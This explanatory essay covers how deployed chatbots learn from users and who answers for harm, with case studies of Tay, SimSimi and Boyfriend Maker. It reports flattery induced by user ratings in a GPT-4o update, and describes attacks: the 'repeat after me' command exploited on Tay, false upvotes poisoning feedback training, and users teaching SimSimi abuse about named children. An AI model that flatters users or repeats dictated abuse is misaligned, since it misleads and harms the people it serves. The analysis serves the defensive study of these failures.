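# Developers' duty to keep deployed AI systems from learning harmful behaviour from users

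## How does a deployed AI system learn from its users?

Many AI systems keep changing after release. Their developers collect what users write, how they rate answers and what they do next, then train the system further on that data. This mostly improves the product, but it can also make it worse. In 2016 hostile users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had begun to flatter people, and the company thought users' ratings had probably contributed to the problem. The duty discussed here is a duty of care to everyone a system reaches while it is still learning. How much it can reasonably require depends on how the system learns, because some forms of learning affect one person, who can undo them by deleting a line of text, while others affect every user and cannot be undone by deleting anything.

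### Models, weights and training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, a model fills that gap more or less at random. Training runs the model through a vast number of sentences and repeatedly makes slight changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more likely to predict the word that actually came next. Eventually the model fills the gap with "right", "around" or "back".

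Training on a sentence slightly shifts the model's weights, which are numbers that countless other sentences have shifted too. Models "do not store text like a database", according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, and they have no access to the training data after training.

An ordinary conversation changes a system's weights only if the developer later trains on it. The conversation then becomes user-supplied training data, which includes messages, ratings, corrections and any other user behaviour that a developer uses to change a system.

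### Four routes into the system

Suppose a user types "You are stupid and everybody hates you", hoping the chatbot will one day say it to someone else. Whether that happens depends on what the developer does with the message.

In the oldest arrangement, users teach the program pairs of questions and answers, and the program repeats the stored answer when someone types the question. SimSimi, a chatbot launched in 2002, learns this way. The Next Web (2016) pointed out that it did not learn automatically, since people entered the new sentences by hand. If a hostile user enters an insult as the answer to "How are you?", anyone who asks may immediately get that insult, word for word. Once somebody reports the reply, the developer can delete the entry. Developers can also act against the users who teach such replies. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2020) presents a chatbot that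 users teach together, with a method for detecting malicious teachers and using what they taught to hold back later ones.

A developer can instead train the model to imitate what users write. Training makes the model more likely to produce the user's message when given the conversation that came before it. In *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain that this makes sense when both sides of a conversation behave alike, because the human's messages then show the model how to talk well. Imitation brought large improvements in a text-adventure game, where the players do behave alike. It fails with an assistant, because users give orders and do not want the assistant to give orders back.

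When a model is trained to imitate its users, an insult in the training data is treated as a correct response. The next version may then insult anyone who talks to it, and not necessarily in the original words, since a model can produce new insults in similar situations. One insult among millions of ordinary messages will hardly change the model's weights, but thousands from a coordinated group might. Removing what the model has learned is much harder than deleting a stored entry. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user withdraws permission for training, the company stops using the data in future runs, but the data stay in runs already under way and in finished models. To remove the influence of a bad message, a developer has to restore an earlier version or train again without the message. Further training against the behaviour is cheaper,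 but it may not erase what the model learned.

For assistants, a more useful source is the user's verdict on an answer. A thumbs up or a pleased follow-up message can become a reward signal, a score used in training to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues had people mark each of a chatbot's answers as satisfactory or not, then trained a small, separate reward model to predict the mark from the conversation and the answer. The chatbot then wrote several candidate answers, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the top-ranked one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related procedure for ChatGPT, called reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and an update shifts the model towards the higher-rated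 ones. Users' approval is one of several signals, alongside correctness and safety, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

When a chatbot is trained on user reactions, a user's insult does not teach it to repeat the insult. The insult counts as displeasure and lowers the score of the answer before it, which may be right if the answer was bad. The harm comes when a hostile user coaxes the chatbot into insulting somebody and then presses thumbs up. Training on that rating can make the next version more likely to insult people, and this affects all its users. Rolling back to an earlier version is not enough, because if the false rating stays in the data, or in a reward model that learned from it, the next round of training can bring the fault back.

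A few failed attempts mistaken for successes can be enough to stop a model from doing its task when it has little else to learn from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on their own attempts at an online shopping task, using only the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In one experiment, three of five copies almost stopped completing purchases after the first night. Each of the three had learned from between one and three failed attempts for which the user had politely said thank you.

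Memory and context, by contrast, change a model's answers without changing its weights. A model's context is the text it reads before it answers: the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions, and any saved notes about the user. BlenderBot 3, for instance, could turn a remark about a black cat into the note "I have a black cat", store it as text and retrieve it later. A user's correction in the context may well improve the model's answers, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that the improvement "is not retained once the feedback is removed". An insult in the context can likewise worsen the model's behaviour for the rest of the conversation and, if saved as a memory, in later conversations with the same user. It does not affect other users, and deleting the memory removes it.

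That containment lasts only as long as the developer keeps the text where it is. A memory that many users share acts like a store of replies. The developer may also train the model on a conversation afterwards, as *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes. The method uses the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message. Seeing that next message, the model can tell how it should have answered, and training moves this hindsight into the weights without ratings or a reward model.

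### Online learning and batch retraining

How quickly harmful behaviour learned from one user reaches others depends on when the system updates. In online learning, the system changes continuously while people use it, with little or no review of their input beforehand. In batch retraining, the developer collects user data over a period, checks it, and then trains and releases a new version. Companies describe both as continual learning, so the two are easy to confuse. The BlenderBot 3 paper uses the word "continually" in its title, but a footnote to that word explains that training runs in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online".

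With online learning, the insult may affect the next user before anyone at the company has seen it, while batch training leaves time for someone to find it first. A developer who doesn't use that time for inspection loses most of the advantage over online learning. Kongsilp's models updated in nightly batches, but no person reviewed the day's reactions before the night's training. Commercial cycles have also become short. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a new version of the company's coding model every five hours, which leaves most of the checking to automatic tools.

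### Where a developer can step in

A developer can first control what a system learns from its users when it collects their messages, since it cannot train on messages it never collects. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes temporary chats and, by default, business customers' conversations. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic asks consumer users to choose whether it may train on their chats. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it keeps the chats of those who agree for five years, so a message can enter a training run long after the user wrote it.

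The next step is filtering, which privacy rules affect. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID before using them. This is sensible for privacy, but a developer who wants to spot a hostile user by the pattern of their messages has to do so before detaching the IDs, or keep some other way of grouping the messages.

During training, the developer decides which signals count, how heavily to weight them, and who judges them. The choice of judge strongly affects how well a model learns. When Kongsilp let the models judge their own work, their average score on a 100-point test reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. Models that learned from the true outcome reached 62 in a week and stayed there. No company knows the true outcome of most conversations, so developers have to rely on an imperfect judge.

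OpenAI says it then tests the new version before release, using fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and finally an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small share of users gets the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The GPT-4o update did well on most of these tests, but none of them measured flattery.

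After release, developers can still monitor a system and roll it back. OpenAI finished rolling out that update on a Friday in April 2025 and watched early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt takes effect quickly but only reduces a problem in the model's weights. Only returning to older weights removes the problem, and the developer can do that only if it has kept an earlier version ready to serve. The rollback also removes any useful changes in the withdrawn version.

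### Training filters and output filters

A training filter removes or relabels data before training, using a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or human review. OpenAI applies such filters to internet text to keep out hate speech, adult content and spam. An output filter instead checks an answer before the user sees it. In BlenderBot 3, a safety classifier and a list of keywords checked each reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if either flagged it.

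The same classifier could be used to filter a model's outputs or its training data. Filtering outputs protects the current user but doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that has learned to insult people will still tend to do so, and users will see any insults the filter misses. Filtering training data can stop the model from learning that tendency, but only in the next version.

A filter can wrongly flag a harmless item (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 100 are abusive. A filter that misses 10% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would remove 90 abusive messages and 198 harmless ones, and let 10 abusive ones into training. Although this filter is fairly accurate, most of the messages it removes are harmless, because harmless messages are much more common.

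A stricter filter usually mistakes fewer failures for successes but misses more real successes. Kongsilp compared two versions of a classifier that read users' reactions and decided which of the model's attempts were worth learning from. The older version took 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, and the stricter one took only 1.0%. But the stricter version recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, against 70% for the older one. The comparison somewhat overstates the stricter version's advantage, because Kongsilp built it after seeing this failure and put a near-copy of one such give-up into its labelling guide. Four of the five models that learned through the stricter filter came close to the best possible result for two weeks and then declined over the next six, on lessons that were clean but too few.

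### Hostile, careless and sincere users

Filters work best against hostile users, who deliberately supply abusive content or false feedback, because abuse often contains recognisable words and the same people tend to return. False ratings are harder to catch because a hostile user's thumbs up looks the same as anyone else's.

Careless users can give wrong feedback without meaning harm, by pressing the wrong button, rating without reading, or giving a reason that does not fit. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), paid reviewers rechecked messages that BlenderBot 3's users had flagged as inappropriate and judged 45.8% of them to be good. Some of those flags may have come from malice or honest disagreement, and developers cannot tell which from the rating alone. Politeness can also mislead. The shoppers in Kongsilp's experiment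 who thanked the model for trying said nothing false, but their thanks were mistaken for approval.

Sincere users are the most awkward case, because the problem lies only in how a developer uses their feedback. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is right for that person but shouldn't become a rule for everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected corrections and complaints from real conversations and had a language model decide which should apply to all future users who asked the same question. The model accepted 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample. The study also found that models repaired their answers considerably more often when given feedback, so a developer who discarded all of it would lose useful information.

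Approval can also be sincere but uninformed. Kongsilp ran another test in which simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders. They could see the conversation but not the company's records. The classifier labelled their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. The customers had thanked the agent because they believed it had done the job.

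## What happened to Tay, and could Microsoft have foreseen it?

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users turning a chatbot abusive. Much of what it posted was text that users had ordered it to repeat, although people usually say that it learned to hate from the internet. The difference affects how much blame Microsoft deserves, because a company can inspect its software's commands before release but not what thousands of strangers will later teach it.

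### A chatbot with a successful relative

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. They designed it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, in the voice of a 19-year-old, and to help the company study conversation. They built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

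Tay was also supposed to improve with use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, quotes Tay's slogan as "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets." On launch day Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person, which resembles the saved memory of a present-day chatbot. CNNMoney (2016) described broader learning, in which one central program picked up new language as people talked to it.

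Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, launched in 2014, had about 40 million users. That figure comes from *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology that its head of research, Peter Lee, published two days after Tay's launch. Lee wrote that XiaoIce's success made the company wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". That question was about whether users would like the bot, and XiaoIce's record was weaker evidence about safety. A Santa Clara University comparison of the two bots quotes the news site Ars Technica, which suggested that Chinese controls on speech might explain why XiaoIce never turned nasty. If that is right, XiaoIce had a protection that Tay would lack on Twitter.

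Lee said that the team had implemented "a lot of filtering", run user studies with varied groups, and stress-tested Tay to make talking to it "a positive experience". Tests with that aim mostly show how a bot treats people who want to enjoy it. Lee also said that the team had prepared for many types of abuse. There is some evidence of this, since Tay gave safe, prepared answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry, and about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed.

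Accounts of Tay's filters differ. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay apparently had no automated filters on specific terms. *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, from BuzzFeed News, cited sources at Microsoft who said it had some filters for vulgarity and the like. Even a good vulgarity filter would have let through "Hitler was right", which contains no vulgar word.

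### Sixteen hours online

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 on launch day, a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. For hours they baited the bot more or less at random and got little but laughs. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would obey the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

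The command let any user write Tay's tweets. A user gave it, Tay agreed, the user typed a slur, and Tay posted the slur. Users often circulated a screenshot of only the last step, so Tay seemed to have come up with the slur itself. In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, Tay declined to comment when a user tried to goad it into an anti-Semitic remark, but made the remark once the user gave the command. Whatever safeguard had worked in conversation did not cover the command. Users also sent Tay a picture of Hitler to exploit a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

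Quartz reported in *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* that Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and blocked users who had prompted them. Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times before signing off shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after its launch. If Thomas and Quartz gave times in the same time zone, the instructions had been on a public forum for about seven hours by then.

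Microsoft's explanation changed as the story grew. In an e-mailed statement that Snopes (2016) reproduced, the company called Tay "a machine learning project" and said it gave inappropriate replies because it was still learning. In the apology, Lee instead described "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability", which he did not identify. He wrote that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

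On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and made the account private. This second failure began with Microsoft's own mistake in connecting Tay to the public, so it cannot be blamed on hostile users. Microsoft never officially brought Tay back, and in December 2016 it released a successor, Zo. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI.

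### Learned, or repeated on command?

Davi Ottenheimer argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay had learned nothing from its abusers. He reported analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the objectionable ones were "almost always dictation". The post gives no exact count, and it describes the examples published at the time as a small, non-random sample. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) was more cautious. It reported, after a search through Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, but some of the odder ones were unprompted.

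BuzzFeed News gave the opposite account, that Tay absorbed hate speech as part of its learning and began to produce it unaided. Yet the article acknowledges that many of its most glaring examples followed the "repeat after me" pattern, and repeating a sentence on command does not show that Tay would later have produced it unprompted. Thomas's original post on Exploring Possibility Space stated that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in other conversations. Thomas withdrew this claim later the same day, after searching for a case and finding none. The search was limited because Thomas had no access to Tay's code and Microsoft had already deleted many tweets.

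Tay certainly produced a few offensive replies that users had not dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up." Neither reply shows that hostile users taught Tay anything that day, because both could have come from the public data Microsoft had collected before launch, or from Tay joining related words without understanding them, which is how Thomas explains the Gervais answer.

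Dictation therefore probably accounts for most of the worst tweets, and the public evidence does not establish that Tay learned any of the rest from its attackers. Nobody outside Microsoft can give the proportions without its logs. The origin of the command is also uncertain. Thomas guessed that a developer had written it as a fixed rule that nobody removed before release, and later pointed to a similar rule in ALICE, an older open-source chatbot.

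A training filter would not have stopped the dictated tweets, because Tay repeated users' sentences without first training on them. An output filter could have stopped many of these tweets, and removing the command would have stopped them all.

### The case that Microsoft should have expected it

Three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), make the fullest ethical case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They write about learning software, meaning any software "that changes its program in response to its interactions". The code of ordinary software stays the same after release, so developers can usually trace an error to its cause and fix it. Learning software keeps changing, and its developers often cannot tell which part of its network produced a given behaviour, so they cannot be confident about what it will do.

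Miller and colleagues infer from this that learning software always has the sort of weakness that users found in Tay, and that developers should expect it. Microsoft's team may not have foreseen this particular attack, but they should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen and reduced that risk before release. Switching Tay off came too late to count as a precaution. Miller and colleagues adapt the proverb about ignorance of the law, writing that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They also hold that those who train a learning system share responsibility for it with its developers, which on a natural reading includes the people who set out to corrupt Tay.

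They set developers four imperatives. The first is to control the environment in which the software starts to learn, so that good contributions add up and bad ones stay isolated. Microsoft could have recruited volunteers, regulated what they fed the bot, and recorded how its replies changed. The second is better law and something like the review boards that examine university research on human subjects. They think such a board would probably have rejected Tay. The third is unusual openness about what the developers do not know, because a board cannot judge a risk that nobody has disclosed. The fourth is more testing, filtering and safety features, and a longer wait before the software affects anyone outside the development team.

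They suggest Candid as a better model. This social network used learning software to score users' posts and hold back the most negative. Because the software wrote nothing itself, it could not insult the public. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since a program that learns to judge conversation does not learn to take part in it, which was Tay's purpose.

Miller and colleagues also claim that people monitoring Tay in its first 24 hours would have kept every offensive tweet from the public, and that the attackers, seeing no result, would probably have thought the bot immune. That could work only if somebody approved each tweet before it appeared, because a person watching the public feed sees an insult when everyone else does. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each can check 12 a minute, so eight or nine reviewers at a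 time would have kept up on average, with more needed at busy hours. They would have missed a few offensive tweets, but Microsoft could easily have paid for this review on the first day. It could hardly have paid for the same review of a bot with as many users as XiaoIce.

### Does expecting trouble amount to foreseeing this harm?

Suppose that Microsoft's team had written down three predictions before the launch:

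- Tay will do something that we do not expect.
- Some users will try to make Tay post racist abuse.
- A user will discover the words "repeat after me" on the first afternoon.

The argument from the nature of learning software supports only the first prediction, which is true of almost any such system and gives a developer no idea what to guard against. No developer can fairly be expected to make the third. Blame depends on the second, because it identifies a kind of harm and points to precautions, such as filtering for racist statements as well as rude words. In negligence cases, courts similarly ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable.

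There is good evidence that Microsoft made the second prediction. The company's apology mentions preparations for abuse, and a prepared answer about Gamergate makes little sense unless somebody expected users to bait the bot. The team anticipated the harm but overlooked one route to it. That oversight is more serious because the route was easy to find. Getting a talking toy to repeat rude words is one of the first things a mischievous child tries, and strangers with no access to the code found the repeat command within six hours of the first 4chan thread.

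If a developer did write the command as a fixed rule, the case against Microsoft would be stronger, but Tay would be a poor illustration of Miller and colleagues' argument. A developer could predict from the code that such a rule would make a public account post whatever a stranger typed, and ordinary testing should have caught the problem. The unpredictability of learning software would not help explain those posts.

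Ignorance of the law is a poor excuse partly because people can look the law up, but nobody can look up what a learning system will do next year, as Miller and colleagues themselves insist. Their version of the proverb makes better sense as a point about taking risks with other people's interests. A developer who knowingly releases an unpredictable system has chosen that risk and cannot later use surprise as an excuse.

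But choosing to take a risk is not always wrong. A spam filter that learns from users' reports is also unpredictable, yet its usual mistake is to put a newsletter in the wrong folder. Unpredictability alone does not make a release wrong. Miller and colleagues sometimes come close to saying that it does, as when they quote their own earlier preference for software that is "boringly predictable", with limits on the use of neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. Their conclusion is milder, and allows a limited release, with warnings, after thorough testing in a controlled environment.

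Online learning poses a difficulty even for the milder version, because tests before release show how a system behaves before the public has taught it anything. Batch retraining largely removes this difficulty, since the developer can test each version before releasing it. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a system that learns continuously from strangers and broadcasts its replies to other strangers, as Microsoft's publicity suggested Tay would.

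Lee offered a partial defence in the apology, writing that Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes" and that doing AI well means working "with many people and often in public forums". Some kinds of misuse do appear only once the public uses a system, but a company can learn from the public without letting a new bot post a hundred unchecked messages a minute on its first day.

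### Is the maker answerable for what users make a bot say?

Soon after the incident, Alex Champandard, who works on creative uses of AI, objected to blaming people who make bots: "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that this confuses a tool with something made by its owner. If Tay had been a kit for building bots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, we might condemn those customers while still discussing whether to regulate the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and encouraged many people to talk to, so Bryson argued that responsibility lay strictly with Microsoft.

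Bryson adds that other makers of Twitter bots already followed better practices than Microsoft, so the company "certainly should have known better". This charge is more specific than one about unpredictability because it compares Microsoft with others doing the same work at the time. Bryson nonetheless praised the company for accepting responsibility, in contrast to a researcher who had denied responsibility for the Twitter bots he made. Bryson thinks that AI systems should never bear moral responsibility themselves, and that keeping it with people and companies takes deliberate policy.

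The Photoshop comparison works best for the dictated tweets, where the user chose every word. Even there it fails on one point, because a picture made in Photoshop appears under its maker's name, whereas the slurs appeared under Tay's, on an account that Microsoft ran and had promoted. The users who dictated them were also to blame, which is consistent with Bryson's argument. Neff and Nagy, who studied the public's reactions to Tay, use the term "symbiotic agency" to describe how people and the bot produced the result together. This may well describe how the tweets came about, but only Microsoft could have removed the command that let users dictate them.

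### The responsibility gap

A more radical defence of developers predates Tay. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so is responsible for using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

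Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Matthias argues that as machines learn more from their surroundings, their makers hand control to those surroundings, including potentially many users whose influence nobody can predict. Such machines have to make mistakes to learn. Society must then either give them up, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms.

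Matthias's responsibility gap cannot cover tweets that Tay merely repeated, because repeating text on command involves no learning. In a footnote relevant to any tweets that Tay did learn to produce, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer of the lift in his example might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it restores much of the responsibility that his main argument removes, since a maker who cannot control each of a machine's actions can still control the decision to release it.

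*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, bases responsibility on the earlier decision to use the technology. For example, a driver who knows that he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew of the risk and chose to drive, even if he did not know when a seizure would come. Similarly, people who deploy a learning system need not predict its particular decisions to be responsible, as long as they know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can follow. The chapter applies this argument mainly to users, such as a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, but it extends easily to Microsoft, which both built and operated Tay.

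The comparison is limited because a driver with epilepsy knows fairly exactly what can go wrong. A developer who knows only that something may go wrong is more like a driver who knows that people sometimes fall ill. The chapter therefore allows for a gap where the consequences are truly unforeseeable, but racist abuse from a bot that talks to anonymous strangers on Twitter is not such a case.

*Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) reviews several other replies, which dispute that responsibility requires control. Santoro and colleagues point to practices such as strict liability, under which people answer for harm they could not have controlled. Nagenborg and colleagues hold that answering for dangerous products is part of being an engineer. These replies show that a society can assign the burden to developers, but not that it would be just to blame a developer who took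 every reasonable precaution, which is Matthias's concern.

Johnson replies that no technology creates a gap by itself. Someone has to design a machine that nobody understands, others have to accept it, and then people have to agree that nobody will answer for it. People can refuse at any of these steps. Johnson cares about accountability, an obligation to explain one's conduct to others who may judge it and impose consequences. A company can owe such an explanation even when it turns out to be blameless, and knowing it may have to give one keeps it under pressure to build safe systems. By this standard, Microsoft's apology was prompt but thin, since it admitted an oversight without explaining how it had happened.

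The apology also raises the question of whether people can close a responsibility gap simply by declaring that they take responsibility, much as they can give permission by saying so. Kiener (2022) examines this question in general terms, but Microsoft's declaration does not really test it. The company took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack, and if that failure was a fault, it was already responsible before Lee wrote the apology.

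Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the responsibility gap, society has to take on big technology firms such as Google and Apple, as well as wealthy people whose money lets them disregard the rules.

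## Which other chatbots picked up harmful behaviour from users?

Four years before Tay, people in Thailand taught the chatbot SimSimi to swear and to insult politicians. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), Microsoft's engineers took ideas from SimSimi and measured the first version of XiaoIce against it in 2014. Microsoft had therefore studied a product whose weakness was already public, though this does not prove that Tay's team had heard about the trouble in Thailand.

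SimSimi, and a dating game that used its engine, replied with sentences that users had written. South Korea's Lee Luda took its replies from users of other apps. Grok, according to its maker, copied the tone of the posts it was answering. A precaution against one of these failures might not have prevented another.

### SimSimi in Thailand

SimSimi started as a marketing robot for an online bedding shop. Its founder, Choi Jeonghoe, told the reporter Han in *Choi Jeonghoe, CEO of Simsimi, "ChatGPT Emergence Will Deepen Winner-Takes-All"* that the first version carried advertising phrases and answered like an automated telephone menu. As more people talked to it, its makers added about 500 words for simple replies and later let users teach it directly. Choi presents the engine's real-time updates as an advantage over language models, which are slow and expensive to update, but those updates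 spread insults just as quickly.

SimSimi became a craze in Thailand early in 2012. The Nation reported that it often made offensive remarks when users typed certain names, particularly those of politicians. The culture minister wanted the developer to help remove rude replies, because the government could not screen SimSimi the way it monitored the internet. Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) quotes a warning from the technology minister that users who posted libellous replies online could face prosecution, even if the program had generated them. The warning was aimed at people who shared the insults, who were easier to find than the users who had taught them to the app.

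According to PRI (2012), the developer agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them from the bot. That could deal with the swearing, but not with insults to politicians that contain no curse words.

Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate* reports that SimSimi's developers switched off Thai under pressure, although it calls the app "effectively banned" and people usually say that Thailand banned it. SimSimi then answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response", but it still produced insults when asked in English about the prime minister. The withdrawal did not last. In 2016, The Next Web listed Thailand among the countries where SimSimi had millions of users, and described most of the app's replies as extremely rude or even racist.

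### Boyfriend Maker and a borrowed engine

Later in 2012, SimSimi's replies appeared in Boyfriend Maker, an iPhone game rated suitable for four-year-olds. Players could dress a virtual boyfriend, cook for him and chat with him. Alexander (2012) reported in *Hey, lil mama* that the game's Japanese studio, 36You, had added SimSimi's engine in an August update, and that the game at one point ranked twelfth among free apps.

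PocketGamer.biz's *Virtual dating app Boyfriend Maker accused of violent sexual content* reports that less than a day of play produced replies about hurting the player during sex and about sexual activity with unconscious children. Suggestive questions triggered most, but not all, of these replies. One customer complained that the virtual boyfriend had described his genitals when asked his name. Alexander says a friend typed "I stole a car" and got the answer that a black man had stolen it.

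Accounts of the game often say that it picked up words from one player's chat and reused them in chats with others. PocketGamer.biz reported this only as speculation among developers. There is stronger evidence that SimSimi's users could deliberately teach the engine replies. A child could be shown a stranger's obscene joke either way, but the two routes call for different precautions. A company can check replies when users submit them, whereas a program that learns from ordinary chat has to filter sentences that users never meant to teach it.

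36You's App Store page carried a disclaimer that the replies were the "sole responsibility" of the third-party engine. Alexander accepted that 36You could not anticipate or vet what the bot would say, but asked whether somebody should have noticed the problem in a game marked for young children. SimSimi, which supplied the replies, had its own app, and that app was rated 17+ and let users report bad language, which was an obvious warning.

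The game disappeared from the App Store in late November. Alexander wrote that Apple had removed it, but PocketGamer.biz could not establish whether Apple or the developer had (*Sexually loaded virtual dating app Boyfriend Maker pulled from App Store*).

About five months later, 36You brought the game back as Boyfriend Plus, still with SimSimi's engine. The new version had a 12+ rating and a button that let players report "evil" replies and remove them from the game. Adult questions drained the boyfriend's energy, and several in a row ended the chat. In a short test, PocketGamer.biz's *'sexually explicit' Boyfriend Maker makes App Store return* found only one adult reply, and innocent questions now seemed to get innocent answers. This is weak evidence that the game was safe, but better evidence against the disclaimer's excuse, because a company can filter its supplier's replies even if it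 cannot read them all in advance.

### Abuse attached to children's names

By 2017 children in Ireland were using SimSimi to bully one another. A few pupils could teach it abuse about a classmate, and it might then repeat that abuse to anyone who typed the classmate's name. The victim did not need to know that the app existed. One mother, whose daughter had never downloaded SimSimi, told The Journal (2017) that she and other parents had searched for their children's names and found "vile, vile comments".

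IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* describes typing several first names into the chatbot and getting sexual insults for most of them. The reply to "Emily" combined a sexist slur with the remark that she "needs to improve her grades big time". A list of banned words could catch the slur but would miss the remark about her grades, which is harmless in most conversations yet could hurt the girl it was written about.

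SimSimi had a "bad words" filter, and users could flag replies. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, described a tool that let users enter their name to stop anyone else from teaching the app replies about it. But many victims did not know about the app, so they could not use the tool. When the mother complained, the company told her to expect a 15-day wait. Users could erase some replies themselves, but beyond a limit each deletion cost a dollar. If a parent removed the app from a child's phone, other users could still see the abuse.

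On 29 March 2017 SimSimi began answering all Irish users with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". It kept responding to users in Northern Ireland, where schools and police were warning parents about it. Liam Hackett of the anti-bullying charity Ditch the Label said the developers had a "duty of care" to suspend the service for young people.

A year later the company suspended the app in Brazil after complaints of sexual messages, bullying and death threats in a product popular with children. It called the suspension inevitable and admitted that SimSimi had had "a significant negative social impact" there. The app later returned to Brazil's App Store, where several reviewers complained that it had become dull. One preferred it with the swearing, so removing the abuse from a product like this also removes something that some of its users came for.

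### The filters SimSimi built

Choi told Han that SimSimi began facing ethical problems abroad in 2016 and spent about three years developing technology to solve them, but the Thai complaints came in 2012. The company has since let outside researchers study its data, so there is better evidence about its filters than about its earlier failures.

*Hate Speech Detection in Chatbot Data Using KoELECTRA* (Shin, Chin and colleagues, 2021), a paper written with SimSimi staff, describes the company's basic method. At least ten people on a panel judged each taught reply against a list of forbidden content, which included explicit sex, bullying and hatred of groups. If four out of ten objected, the reply got a "bad word score" of 0.4.

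Shin and colleagues took 351,432 scored Korean replies and used most of them to train a classifier to sort replies into low, medium and high score bands. It put 86.1% of the test replies in the right band, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was lower, at 0.66 out of 1. It often missed misspelt abuse. The classifier was given only the reply, not the question before it, and tended to treat statements by members of minorities as hateful. For example, someone had taught SimSimi to answer "You gay?" with "I'm gay". The panel scored this 0.1, but the classifier put it in the medium band.

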